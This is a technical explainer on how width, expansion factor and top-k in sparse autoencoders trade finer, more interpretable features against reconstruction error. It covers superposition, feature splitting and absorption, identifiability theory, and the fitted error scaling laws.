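# Width, expansion factor and top-k in sparse autoencoders: finer features against better reconstruction

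## What width, expansion factor and k control

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. The larger network, called the subject model, turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and revises that vector layer by layer. An SAE takes the vector at one layer and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers choose the SAE's width, which is the number of directions in the dictionary, and k, which is the number of directions that may contribute to any one token. Both choices affect how closely the sum matches the original vector and what the individual directions mean.

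### Why the dictionary is larger than the vector

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation. Suppose a model represents each feature, a property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its activation space. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A model that tolerates slight overlaps can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause interference, since reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

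Interference matters less when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which two features share a single number. The first adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value indicates the first and a negative value the second. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens on one input in 10,000 if each appears independently on 1% of inputs.

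Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far results from toy networks carry over to real ones. But if real models do store features this way, a method that returns at most d directions, such as principal component analysis, has too few directions to give each feature its own. An SAE can have more than d. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast it with the classic autoencoder, which compresses its input through a much smaller hidden layer. An SAE's hidden layer can be larger than its input because only a few of its units may be active at once. This assumes that any single passage touches on only a few of the many concepts in a whole corpus.

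### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

The standard design has one hidden layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the baseline version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector of length d, the hidden size of the subject model. The SAE subtracts a learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, also of length d, at the start and adds it back at the end. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has n rows of length d, one for each hidden unit, or latent. Multiplying by it gives each latent a score (its pre-activation) for how well $x$ lines up with that latent's encoder direction. The vector $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts each of the n scores, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which gives the n latent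 activations $z$. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has n columns of length d. Column i is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, scaled by its activation.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. Without it, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token. Suppose a feature is present with strength a, and a single latent has exactly the right decoder direction, of length 1. An activation of z gives a squared error of (a − z)² and a penalty of λz, and their sum is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The latent therefore stays off when the feature is weaker than λ/2, as intended, but it also underestimates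 every stronger feature by λ/2, an unwanted effect that researchers call shrinkage.

Training can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making activations smaller and decoder directions longer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's work on SAEs trained on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevented this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

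TopK SAEs drop the penalty. Gao and colleagues keep the decoder and replace the encoder with

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

where TopK leaves the k largest scores as they are and sets all others to zero. With scores of 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and 1.7 and k = 2, the result is 3.1, 0, 2.2 and 0. The main loss is then the squared error alone, and since no term rewards small activations, the L1 penalty's bias towards them goes away.

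Top-k autoencoders were trained on images before they were used on language models. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014, first circulated in 2013), Makhzani and Frey trained them on handwritten digits. A large k (100) gave very local fragments of strokes, and k = 40 gave longer strokes, because fewer units had to account for the same picture. They also found a problem that recurs at every scale. When k was 15 from the start, some hidden units were selected early and kept being reinforced, while others stopped learning. To address this, they started at k = 100 and lowered it to 15 over the first half of training.

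### Setting the number of active latents

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents with a non-zero activation per token. In a TopK SAE, L0 equals k, so the researcher sets it directly. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the average per token is still k, but more complex tokens can have more than k active latents.

With an L1 penalty there is no such setting. The researcher chooses λ, trains the SAE, and counts how many latents fire; if the count is wrong, the only recourse is another λ and another training run. JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, are also indirect but avoid shrinkage. Each latent i has its own learned threshold θᵢ. A score s below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged:

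$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(s) = s\,H(s - \theta)$$

with H equal to 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, whatever their size. In the one-latent case from before, switching the latent on costs λ and leaving it off costs an error of a², so it pays to switch it on when a exceeds √λ, and then at full strength. To compare designs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a series of SAEs with different λ (or different k, for TopK) and plotted reconstruction quality against the L0 that came out. They also describe a variant whose penalty grows as L0 departs from a chosen target, which brings JumpReLU close to the convenience of TopK. Google DeepMind's large open suite, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released for the Gemma 2 models, consists of JumpReLU SAEs, so a reader who compares them with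 TopK dictionaries has to match them on measured L0.

### A worked example of size

Width n is hard to interpret without the size d of the vector under study, so researchers often quote the expansion factor, n/d. The encoder and decoder each have n × d weights, or 2 × n × d in total. For a subject model with a hidden size of 2,048, the offsets add less than 0.03% to that total.

| Width (n) | Expansion factor | Weights (2nd) | Share of latents active at k = 50 | Average latent fires once in |
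|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 16 | 134 million | 0.15% | 655 tokens |
| 131,072 | 64 | 537 million | 0.038% | 2,621 tokens |
| 1,048,576 | 512 | 4.3 billion | 0.0048% | 20,972 tokens |

The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes SAEs of the two smaller widths for models with this hidden size, the wider ones for mixture-of-experts models only. One of these models has 48 layers, so a full set of SAEs at the 131,072 width, one per layer, has almost 26 billion weights. For Qwen3-1.7B, which also has a hidden size of 2,048, a million-latent SAE for a single layer would have about two and a half times as many weights as the model itself. Storage can become a problem at much smaller widths. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes a more compact design, describes storage as painful in practice for a model of this hidden size, where its standard dictionary has only 16,384 latents.

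k can stay at 50 or 100 while the width grows 32-fold, because the two count different things. Width is the number of properties the dictionary can distinguish across all text, while k is the number it can use to describe one token in one context. That token's vector is the same whichever dictionary describes it. If a wider dictionary has a latent for "European capital" where a narrower one had only "city", that latent still takes up one of the 50 places available for the word "Paris". The encoder's computation grows with width because it has to score all n latents, but the decoder only adds up k columns, which at k = 50 takes 102,400 multiplications in every row of the table.

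The two numbers vary separately in published SAEs. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. At a hidden size of 2,048, *SAEPO* (2026), a method that guides reinforcement learning with SAE latents, uses 65,536 latents with an average k of 8, whereas *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses 16,384 latents with a k of 64.

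Picking one latent out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, and picking one out of 1,048,576 takes 20, so at the same k of 50, the wider dictionary can convey more about the vector even without counting the activation strengths. Gao and colleagues therefore warn that comparing errors across widths is not quite fair, because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily.

### Measures of error

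Raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers divide it by the error of a trivial predictor that always outputs the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Gao and colleagues call normalised mean squared error, is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always predicting the mean. Variance explained is 1 − FVU. The three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

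FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, but a direction with high variance may have little influence on what the subject model does next. Downstream loss measures that influence. The researcher runs the subject model, replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run on it, and records how much the model's error in predicting the next token rises. Some papers then rescale the result, which can make the reconstruction seem better than it is. On one common scale, 0% means the damage from setting the activation to zero and 100% means no damage. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2%, yet they estimate that GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicts text about as well as a model trained with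 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Nominal width can also overstate how many latents an SAE uses, because some may be dead. A latent is usually counted as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. In a TopK SAE, a latent that never reaches the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the main loss and tends to stay dead. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the 34 million latents in their largest dictionary were dead at the end of training, which left roughly 12 million working.

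### Words for what the latents capture

Error measures don't show what property a latent responds to. Granularity is how specific that property is. A latent that fires on any text about music is coarse, one that fires on text about musical instruments is finer, and one that fires only on text about bowed string instruments is finer still.

In feature splitting, a wider SAE has several specific latents where a narrower one has a single general latent. For example, if a narrow SAE has one latent for musical instruments, a wider SAE trained on the same activations may instead have separate latents for pianos, violins and drums.

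In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose the wider SAE has both an instrument latent and a violin latent. Representing the word "violin" with both uses two active latents. If the violin latent's decoder direction also includes the instrument direction, the violin latent is enough by itself, and the instrument latent doesn't fire on "violin" but still fires on "piano" and "drum". A researcher who used the instrument latent to find every mention of an instrument would miss the violins and have no obvious sign of the error.

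In feature mixing, which some papers call hedging, one latent instead combines several features. For example, instruments and concert halls often appear in the same texts. If an SAE has too few latents to represent them separately, or k is too small for both latents to be active at once, it may learn a single latent whose direction blends the two. That latent also activates on text about a violin in a repair shop, where it adds some of the concert hall feature to the reconstruction.

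### Reconstruction and recovery

FVU and downstream loss indicate how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations, but they don't settle whether its latents match the features that the subject model uses. Templeton and colleagues describe their training loss as only a proxy for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without finding any structure in them. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1, which can assign every possible activation vector its own latent and so act as a lookup table. Good reconstruction also becomes trivial as k approaches d, because any d linearly independent directions can represent a d-dimensional vector exactly. Conversely, an SAE can have reconstruction error even when the directions it has learned are correct. This happens when a latent's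 activation is too small, or when the dictionary covers only a small share of the features, such as a tenth.

Many papers, including those of Templeton and Rajamanoharan and their colleagues, call the latents themselves "features", which tends to hide the distinction between the two. Shi and colleagues use separate words because the claim that a latent corresponds to a feature needs proof. They also stress that width is a setting, not a count of anything in the subject model, and cite the Gemma Scope release's caution that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. The term "feature" is itself loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively used the one in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. Researchers can compute reconstruction error for any subject model whose activations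 are available, but checking whether latents match features requires independent knowledge of the features, which is usually missing for a trained language model.

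## What theory predicts when a dictionary grows

The lookup table that Gao and colleagues describe reconstructs every activation vector perfectly at k = 1 but finds no structure. It may not be obvious that a single encoder layer can work this way, since a latent tuned to one vector also gets a high score on similar vectors and on longer ones. A suitable bias solves the problem. Give latent i the encoder direction cᵢ and the bias −½‖cᵢ‖². Since

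$$\lVert x-c_i\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\left(c_i\cdot x - \tfrac12\lVert c_i\rVert^2\right)$$

the latent with the highest score is the one whose cᵢ lies nearest to x, and at k = 1 all the others stay off. A decoder direction of 2cᵢ/‖cᵢ‖² then returns cᵢ exactly when x equals cᵢ. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, prove a general version of this result for any k, and describe SAEs as a generalisation of k-means clustering, which assigns each point to its nearest centre. As the width grows, the clusters shrink and the error approaches zero, while L0 stays at 1. Low error and high sparsity therefore can't define a good dictionary by themselves.

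Budd and colleagues also work out which autoencoder would be most accurate if it could treat each region of activation space separately. It would find each region's average and add that region's principal components. Its error is lower than an SAE's, but the same entry in its code means unrelated things in different regions. An SAE gives up some accuracy to use one set of directions in every region.

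### Counting the information in a code

A TopK SAE with n latents, k of them active, can choose the active set in C(n, k) ways, so the choice can carry at most log₂ C(n, k) bits. For n = 32,768 and k = 50, that is about 536 bits. Quadrupling the width raises it to 636 bits, while doubling k raises it to 975. Each doubling of the width adds only about one bit per active latent, so at k = 50 the width would have to grow more than 400-fold to match the effect of doubling k. The choice carries less information in a real SAE, because some latents fire far more often than others and many fire together. But the count still shows why increasing the width and increasing k are not interchangeable ways to improve accuracy.

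Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing between SAEs by counting bits. They imagine sending a friend the latent activations for each token, along with a decoder that turns them back into activation vectors. Among SAEs that reach the same error, they prefer the one with the shortest message. For a code with L0 active latents and B bits of precision for each activation strength, they bound the length per token by

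$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

This slightly overstates the number of bits needed, since it also counts bits for the order in which the latents are listed. A wider dictionary raises log₂ n, so L0 must fall enough to offset the increase. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person can understand each latent separately from the others, which excludes codes that are short but unreadable.

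They apply the formula to GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. At 7 bits per number, sending a vector directly takes 5,376 bits. A published SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average, takes 1,405. A lookup table with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has L0 = 1 but takes 2,006 bits, about 1,999 to identify the latent and 7 for its strength. (The paper gives 13,993, which is the product of 7 and 1,999, not their sum.) With either figure, the lookup table takes more bits than the SAE. The comparison is a little unfair because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing. The count also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. That is reasonable for a fixed dictionary and a lot of data, but a lookup table gains a new decoder direction with every new vector, so its full description is even longer.

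Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on handwritten digits by training BatchTopK SAEs of many widths to the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an SAE between the two extremes, whose latents were strokes that several digits share. The result is attractive, but digits are an easy case because strokes are obviously sensible parts of them. The researcher also still has to choose how much error to tolerate, and a different tolerance can favour a different width.

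### Why splitting pays

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for musical instruments. The vectors for violins, pianos and drums each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the latent's decoder direction. The best activation for any of them is 0.9, which leaves a squared error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A separate violin latent removes this error for violins and still uses only one of the k active latents allowed per token. If violins occur on a fraction p of tokens, the new latent lowers the average error by 0.19p.

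The same latent could instead represent a property that the dictionary lacks. If that property also has length 1, is perpendicular to every direction in the dictionary and occurs on a fraction q of tokens, representing it lowers the average error by q. The violin latent lowers the error more if violins are more than about 5.3 times as common as the missing property. An added latent lowers the loss most where frequency times the error removed per occurrence is largest, and that may be in a common family that the dictionary already represents roughly.

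Splitting can also reduce the number of active latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. A dictionary with one latent for each feature uses two latents when both are present. A dictionary with one latent each for A alone, B alone and the two together never uses more than one. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but adding the combination latent lowers the average number of active latents from p_A + p_B to p_A + p_B − p_AB, where p_AB is the probability that both features are present.

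Description length gives a different answer for weakly related features. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens, and the two-latent code uses 0.938 bits per token to specify which latents are on, against 0.954 for the three-latent code. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, the three-latent code uses only 0.685 bits. A separate latent for the combination is then useful because it summarizes a common pattern, but when A and B are independent it only duplicates what their own latents already express.

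### Features that can occupy many latents

In the violin example, the gain stops once each instrument has its own latent. It may continue for a feature manifold, a feature whose values form a curve or surface in activation space instead of lying along a single direction. A model might, for example, represent the days of the week around a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. An SAE could use dozens of latents on the circle before the loss levelled off.

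To find out what this does to a whole dictionary, they treat training as a problem of allocating latents. Feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, which leave a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) whenever it occurs. The best dictionary minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = n$$

This assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap and that absorption breaks the first assumption.

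If every feature is a single direction of fixed strength, each needs only one latent. The best dictionary of n latents then covers the n most frequent features, so doubling the width doubles the number of features found. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), the loss above its floor falls as n^−α.

Manifolds change the picture. Suppose that the loss on each feature falls as nᵢ^−β, so that a small β means slow but continuing gains. At the best allocation, one more latent must be worth the same to every feature, since otherwise moving a latent would lower the loss. The value of one more latent to feature i is proportional to pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β), and setting this equal for all features gives

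$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

When β is larger than α, γ is below 1, and the number of features found still grows in proportion to the width n. When β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents however wide the SAE becomes, so the number of features found grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a tenfold increase in width finds about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

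The loss follows a power law in both cases, as n^−α or n^−β. Error falling smoothly as width grows is therefore not evidence that the added latents represent new features.

Whether real SAEs are in the bad regime depends on α and β, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire, measured slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope should equal −(1+α), which would make α negative, outside the range the derivation covers. A second estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses the scaling laws of language models and puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

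The evidence on β is more informative. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, low enough for the problem to arise at most of these values of α. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's intensity varied, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had apparently learned a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis. They regard this case as the more realistic one and as probably the best argument against the worry.

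Decoder directions provide another check, since latents that divide up one low-dimensional manifold should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours. Gemma Scope SAEs had few such latents. SAEs for the image model Inception-v1 had more, though these could be duplicates. All the toy SAEs used ReLU or JumpReLU, and using top-k with a small k might change the outcome. Describing a point by its position along the manifold's axes takes about as many active latents as the manifold has dimensions, while describing it by the small patch it falls in takes only one.

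### Why absorption pays

Absorption can occur even when every feature is a single direction and the dictionary has room for all of them. It requires a parent feature, such as "musical instrument", and a child feature that implies it, such as "violin". Let their directions f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular unit vectors. The activation vector is f₁ + f₂ for a violin and f₁ for any other instrument. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) analyse a family of SAEs in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent latent has encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁. The child latent has encoder direction f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

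| Activation vector | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (another instrument) | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ (a violin) | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. Without its constant factor λ, the L1 penalty is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, where p₁₁ is the probability of a violin and p₁₀ is the probability of another instrument. The penalty therefore falls steadily as δ rises. If instruments occur on 25% of tokens and violins on 5%, it drops from 0.30 with no absorption (δ = 0) to 0.25 with full absorption (δ = 1), when the parent latent no longer fires on violins.

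Full absorption lowers the penalty even when the penalty accounts for the child's decoder direction growing to length √2. If the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, as in the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, full absorption lowers it from 0.30 to about 0.27.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so this proof doesn't cover them directly, but training also favors absorption in them if k is too small for all the features present. With full absorption, one latent replaces two on every violin token, which frees one of the k active slots for another latent that can reduce the remaining error. Partial absorption doesn't free a slot, and full absorption has no such benefit if k is large enough to represent every feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs they trained on a Llama model.

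The proof also assumes that feature strengths are fixed and that the child never occurs without its parent. In toy SAEs trained without these conditions, Chanin and colleagues saw weaker forms of the effect. When the parent's strength varied, its latent usually fired weakly alongside the child's, as a correction. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the child's latent took over part of the parent's direction.

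A wider dictionary allows more absorption because a child can take over its parent's direction only if it has its own latent. In a narrow dictionary, the instrument latent has to cover nearly every instrument. For example, 1,000 kinds of instrument might have frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the ten most common have their own latents and absorb the parent completely, the instrument latent misses 39% of all mentions. If the hundred most common do so, it misses 69%. The wider dictionary contains more detail, but its general latent is a worse detector of the general property. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs and found that it was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries.

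Choosing by description length wouldn't remove the incentive for absorption. With the probabilities above, encoding which latents are on takes 1.098 bits per token for separate instrument and violin latents and 1.008 bits for the fully absorbed pair. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a hierarchical code, which specifies whether the token is a violin only if it is an instrument, is shorter than a code with mutually exclusive latents. Here the hierarchical code takes 0.992 bits and leaves the instrument latent intact. An ordinary SAE can't make one latent conditional on another, so the shortest code requires a different architecture.

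### When training can identify the true features

Training may favour a dictionary other than the true one, as argued above. Separately, several dictionaries may satisfy the objective equally well. Features are identifiable if the data and the objective determine them uniquely, apart from their order.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that activations are sums of independent, non-negative features and that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. Their SAE has no biases and uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding. They show that if the width is at least the number of features, an SAE with the true directions minimises the error as the features become so sparse that almost every input contains at most one feature. They prove that this solution is unique only when the width equals the number of features.

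Outside this extreme, an SAE can have the correct directions and still compute the wrong activations. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. When the features' strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE's activations are 0.3, 0 and 0, because each feature's score includes negative contributions from the other two.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the encoder and decoder share a matrix. It assumes sparse, non-negative features that add linearly, and approximates the loss by treating the features one at a time. This approximation requires inputs to contain at most one feature on average, and becomes accurate only well below that level. Under it, the loss is zero only if the SAE reconstructs each feature direction when that feature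 appears alone. When latents outnumber features, many solutions meet these conditions, including some in which no latent matches any true feature. Neither theory covers the usual case of an SAE with 50 active latents per token.

Even when multiple solutions exist, training can find a good one. Tang and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16,000 latents on synthetic data with 1,000 known features, and it closely recovered 85% of those features.

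Tang and colleagues also prove that training can stall at solutions with a positive loss. Their simplest example has two perpendicular features and two latents at k = 1. One latent fires on both features and outputs their average, while the other is dead. The loss is 1, though it could be 0 if both latents worked. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss as long as the same latents fire on the same features. Such points exist for every grouping in which some latents respond to several features, provided an encoder can produce that grouping, and they persist when the width exceeds the number of features. Extra width therefore doesn't guarantee that mixed latents separate, but the proof doesn't establish how often training ends at one of these points. Similarly, their theorem on absorption shows that hierarchies make absorbed patterns possible, not that those patterns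 have a lower loss.

Other work starts from the problem of finding a short list of directions that add up to a given vector. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions for identifying features even when their number is unknown. One condition limits how many features can be present in one data point. The features identified are the minimal set that accounts for the data. A dictionary full of split latents is larger than this set, and the usual SAE loss doesn't penalise the excess.

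*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) stresses that dictionary directions must not be too similar if the active latents are to be uniquely recoverable. A classical sufficient condition in sparse coding is

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where μ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions. For k = 50, μ has to be below about 0.01. No dictionary of 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions can achieve that, since some pair must have a similarity of at least 0.02. If splitting produces even one pair with a similarity of 0.9, the condition guarantees uniqueness only at k = 1. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical inputs may be much easier, but splitting pushes the dictionary in the wrong direction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes it as poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn satisfy any such condition.

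The encoder may be a further obstacle. The guarantees apply to methods that search for the best combination of directions, but an SAE scores all its latents in one nearly linear step. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, this step is too weak to find the same solutions. Shi and colleagues report that a purely linear map needs a hidden size nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination of them, while a search method can do so with a hidden size linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. The hidden size is set by the subject model, so a wider SAE doesn't relax this requirement.

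The subject model can also make recovery impossible before any SAE is trained. In the framework of *Complete or Sparse* (2026), sparse coding can recover features from neurons that mix them if the features are sparse and no small group of their directions is linearly dependent. If the network has too few neurons for the features it effectively has to represent, it distorts those features nonlinearly, and they are generally no longer identifiable.

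## How reconstruction error falls as width and k grow

Researchers can use a smooth fall in error to estimate how accurately a wider dictionary or a larger k will reconstruct activations, but they can't use it to determine whether the added latents represent new features, as the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues shows. The standard measurements come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a family of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, including GPT-4 itself. They took activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models. They centred each vector and scaled it to length 1 so that tokens with large activations wouldn't dominate the error, and they split the text into stretches of 64 tokens.

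### A joint law for width and k

For GPT-4, they trained SAEs with k between 32 and 512 until the error stopped improving, and fitted the results with

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

L is the normalised error (the FVU), and the six fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For a fixed k, the first term is a power law in width, proportional to n^−a with a = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k. The second term doesn't depend on width, so increasing the width can't reduce the error below it.

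With n = 32,768 and k = 32, ln n is 10.40 and ln k is 3.47. The first exponent is then −0.50 + 0.90 − 0.18 − 1.51 = −1.29, which gives a first term of 0.276. The floor is exp(−1.61), or 0.199. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Width (n) | k | First term | Floor | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 32 | 0.276 | 0.199 | 0.47 |
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.42 |
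| 32,768 | 128 | 0.216 | 0.177 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.34 |

Quadrupling k lowers the error more than quadrupling the width does, and doing both lowers it further. Because γ is negative, increasing the width also helps more when k is large. Doubling the width removes 11% of the first term at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128. A plausible reason is that a new latent lowers the error only on tokens where it ranks among the top k, and a latent for a minor property of the token rarely ranks that high when k is small.

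According to the law, doubling k from 50 to 100 at a width of 32,768 lowers the error about as much as making the dictionary 2.6 times as wide. Counting the possible sets of active latents suggested that the dictionary would have to be more than 400 times as wide. The count only measures how many sets the SAE can choose from. A wider dictionary also has directions closer to the vectors it must reconstruct, as when a violin latent replaces a general instrument latent, so each active latent removes more of the error.

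### The floor and the limits of the law

The floor makes up between 42% and 53% of the error in the table. It can't be strictly true, since an infinitely wide SAE can reconstruct everything, so Gao and colleagues had expected no floor. They included one because it made the fit much better. Taken literally, it would mean that no SAE with k = 32 could explain more than about 80% of the variance in GPT-4's activations, however wide it was.

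"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" doesn't fully explain the floor that reconstruction error approaches as width grows, but it offers a hypothesis that activations contain a spectrum of components, some with much less structure than others, and that error on the less structured ones falls more slowly. In a test of the extreme case, the error of SAEs with k = 32 trained on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors fell as n^−0.04, where n is the width, compared with roughly n^−0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small, which has the same hidden size. At these rates, halving the error takes about 34 million times the width for the random vectors and about 14 times the width for the real activations. Error from a component as unstructured as the random vectors would therefore look constant over any range of widths that a researcher could train.

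A second fit from the same study also suggests that the error floor isn't a fixed limit. Gao and colleagues plotted error against training compute for SAEs with up to about ten million latents, and the fitted floor was 0.09. The joint law gives a floor between 0.16 and 0.20 for the values of k they used.

The law also fails when k approaches the hidden size d, because reconstruction becomes trivial. An SAE can then reconstruct well by learning the k directions along which activations vary most, much as principal component analysis does, and using them on nearly every token. Gao and colleagues looked for these dense solutions in GPT-2 small by measuring how often the 768 most active latents fire. The solutions began to appear at k = 256 and were prominent at k = 512, where the error also became much less sensitive to width and results on their probe tests for known features got worse.

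Raising k after training doesn't give the same benefit as training with a larger k. When Gao and colleagues ran a trained TopK SAE with more active latents than it used in training, the error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially. Each k in the law therefore comes from a separate training run.

### Other data, models and layers

The six numbers describe one layer of one model, so the general pattern matters more than the values. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in text embeddings, which represent a whole document as one vector. They trained TopK SAEs on the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers, with k from 16 to 128 and expansion factors from 2 to 9. The error fell as n^−0.12 to n^−0.18, and it fell faster with n when k was larger.

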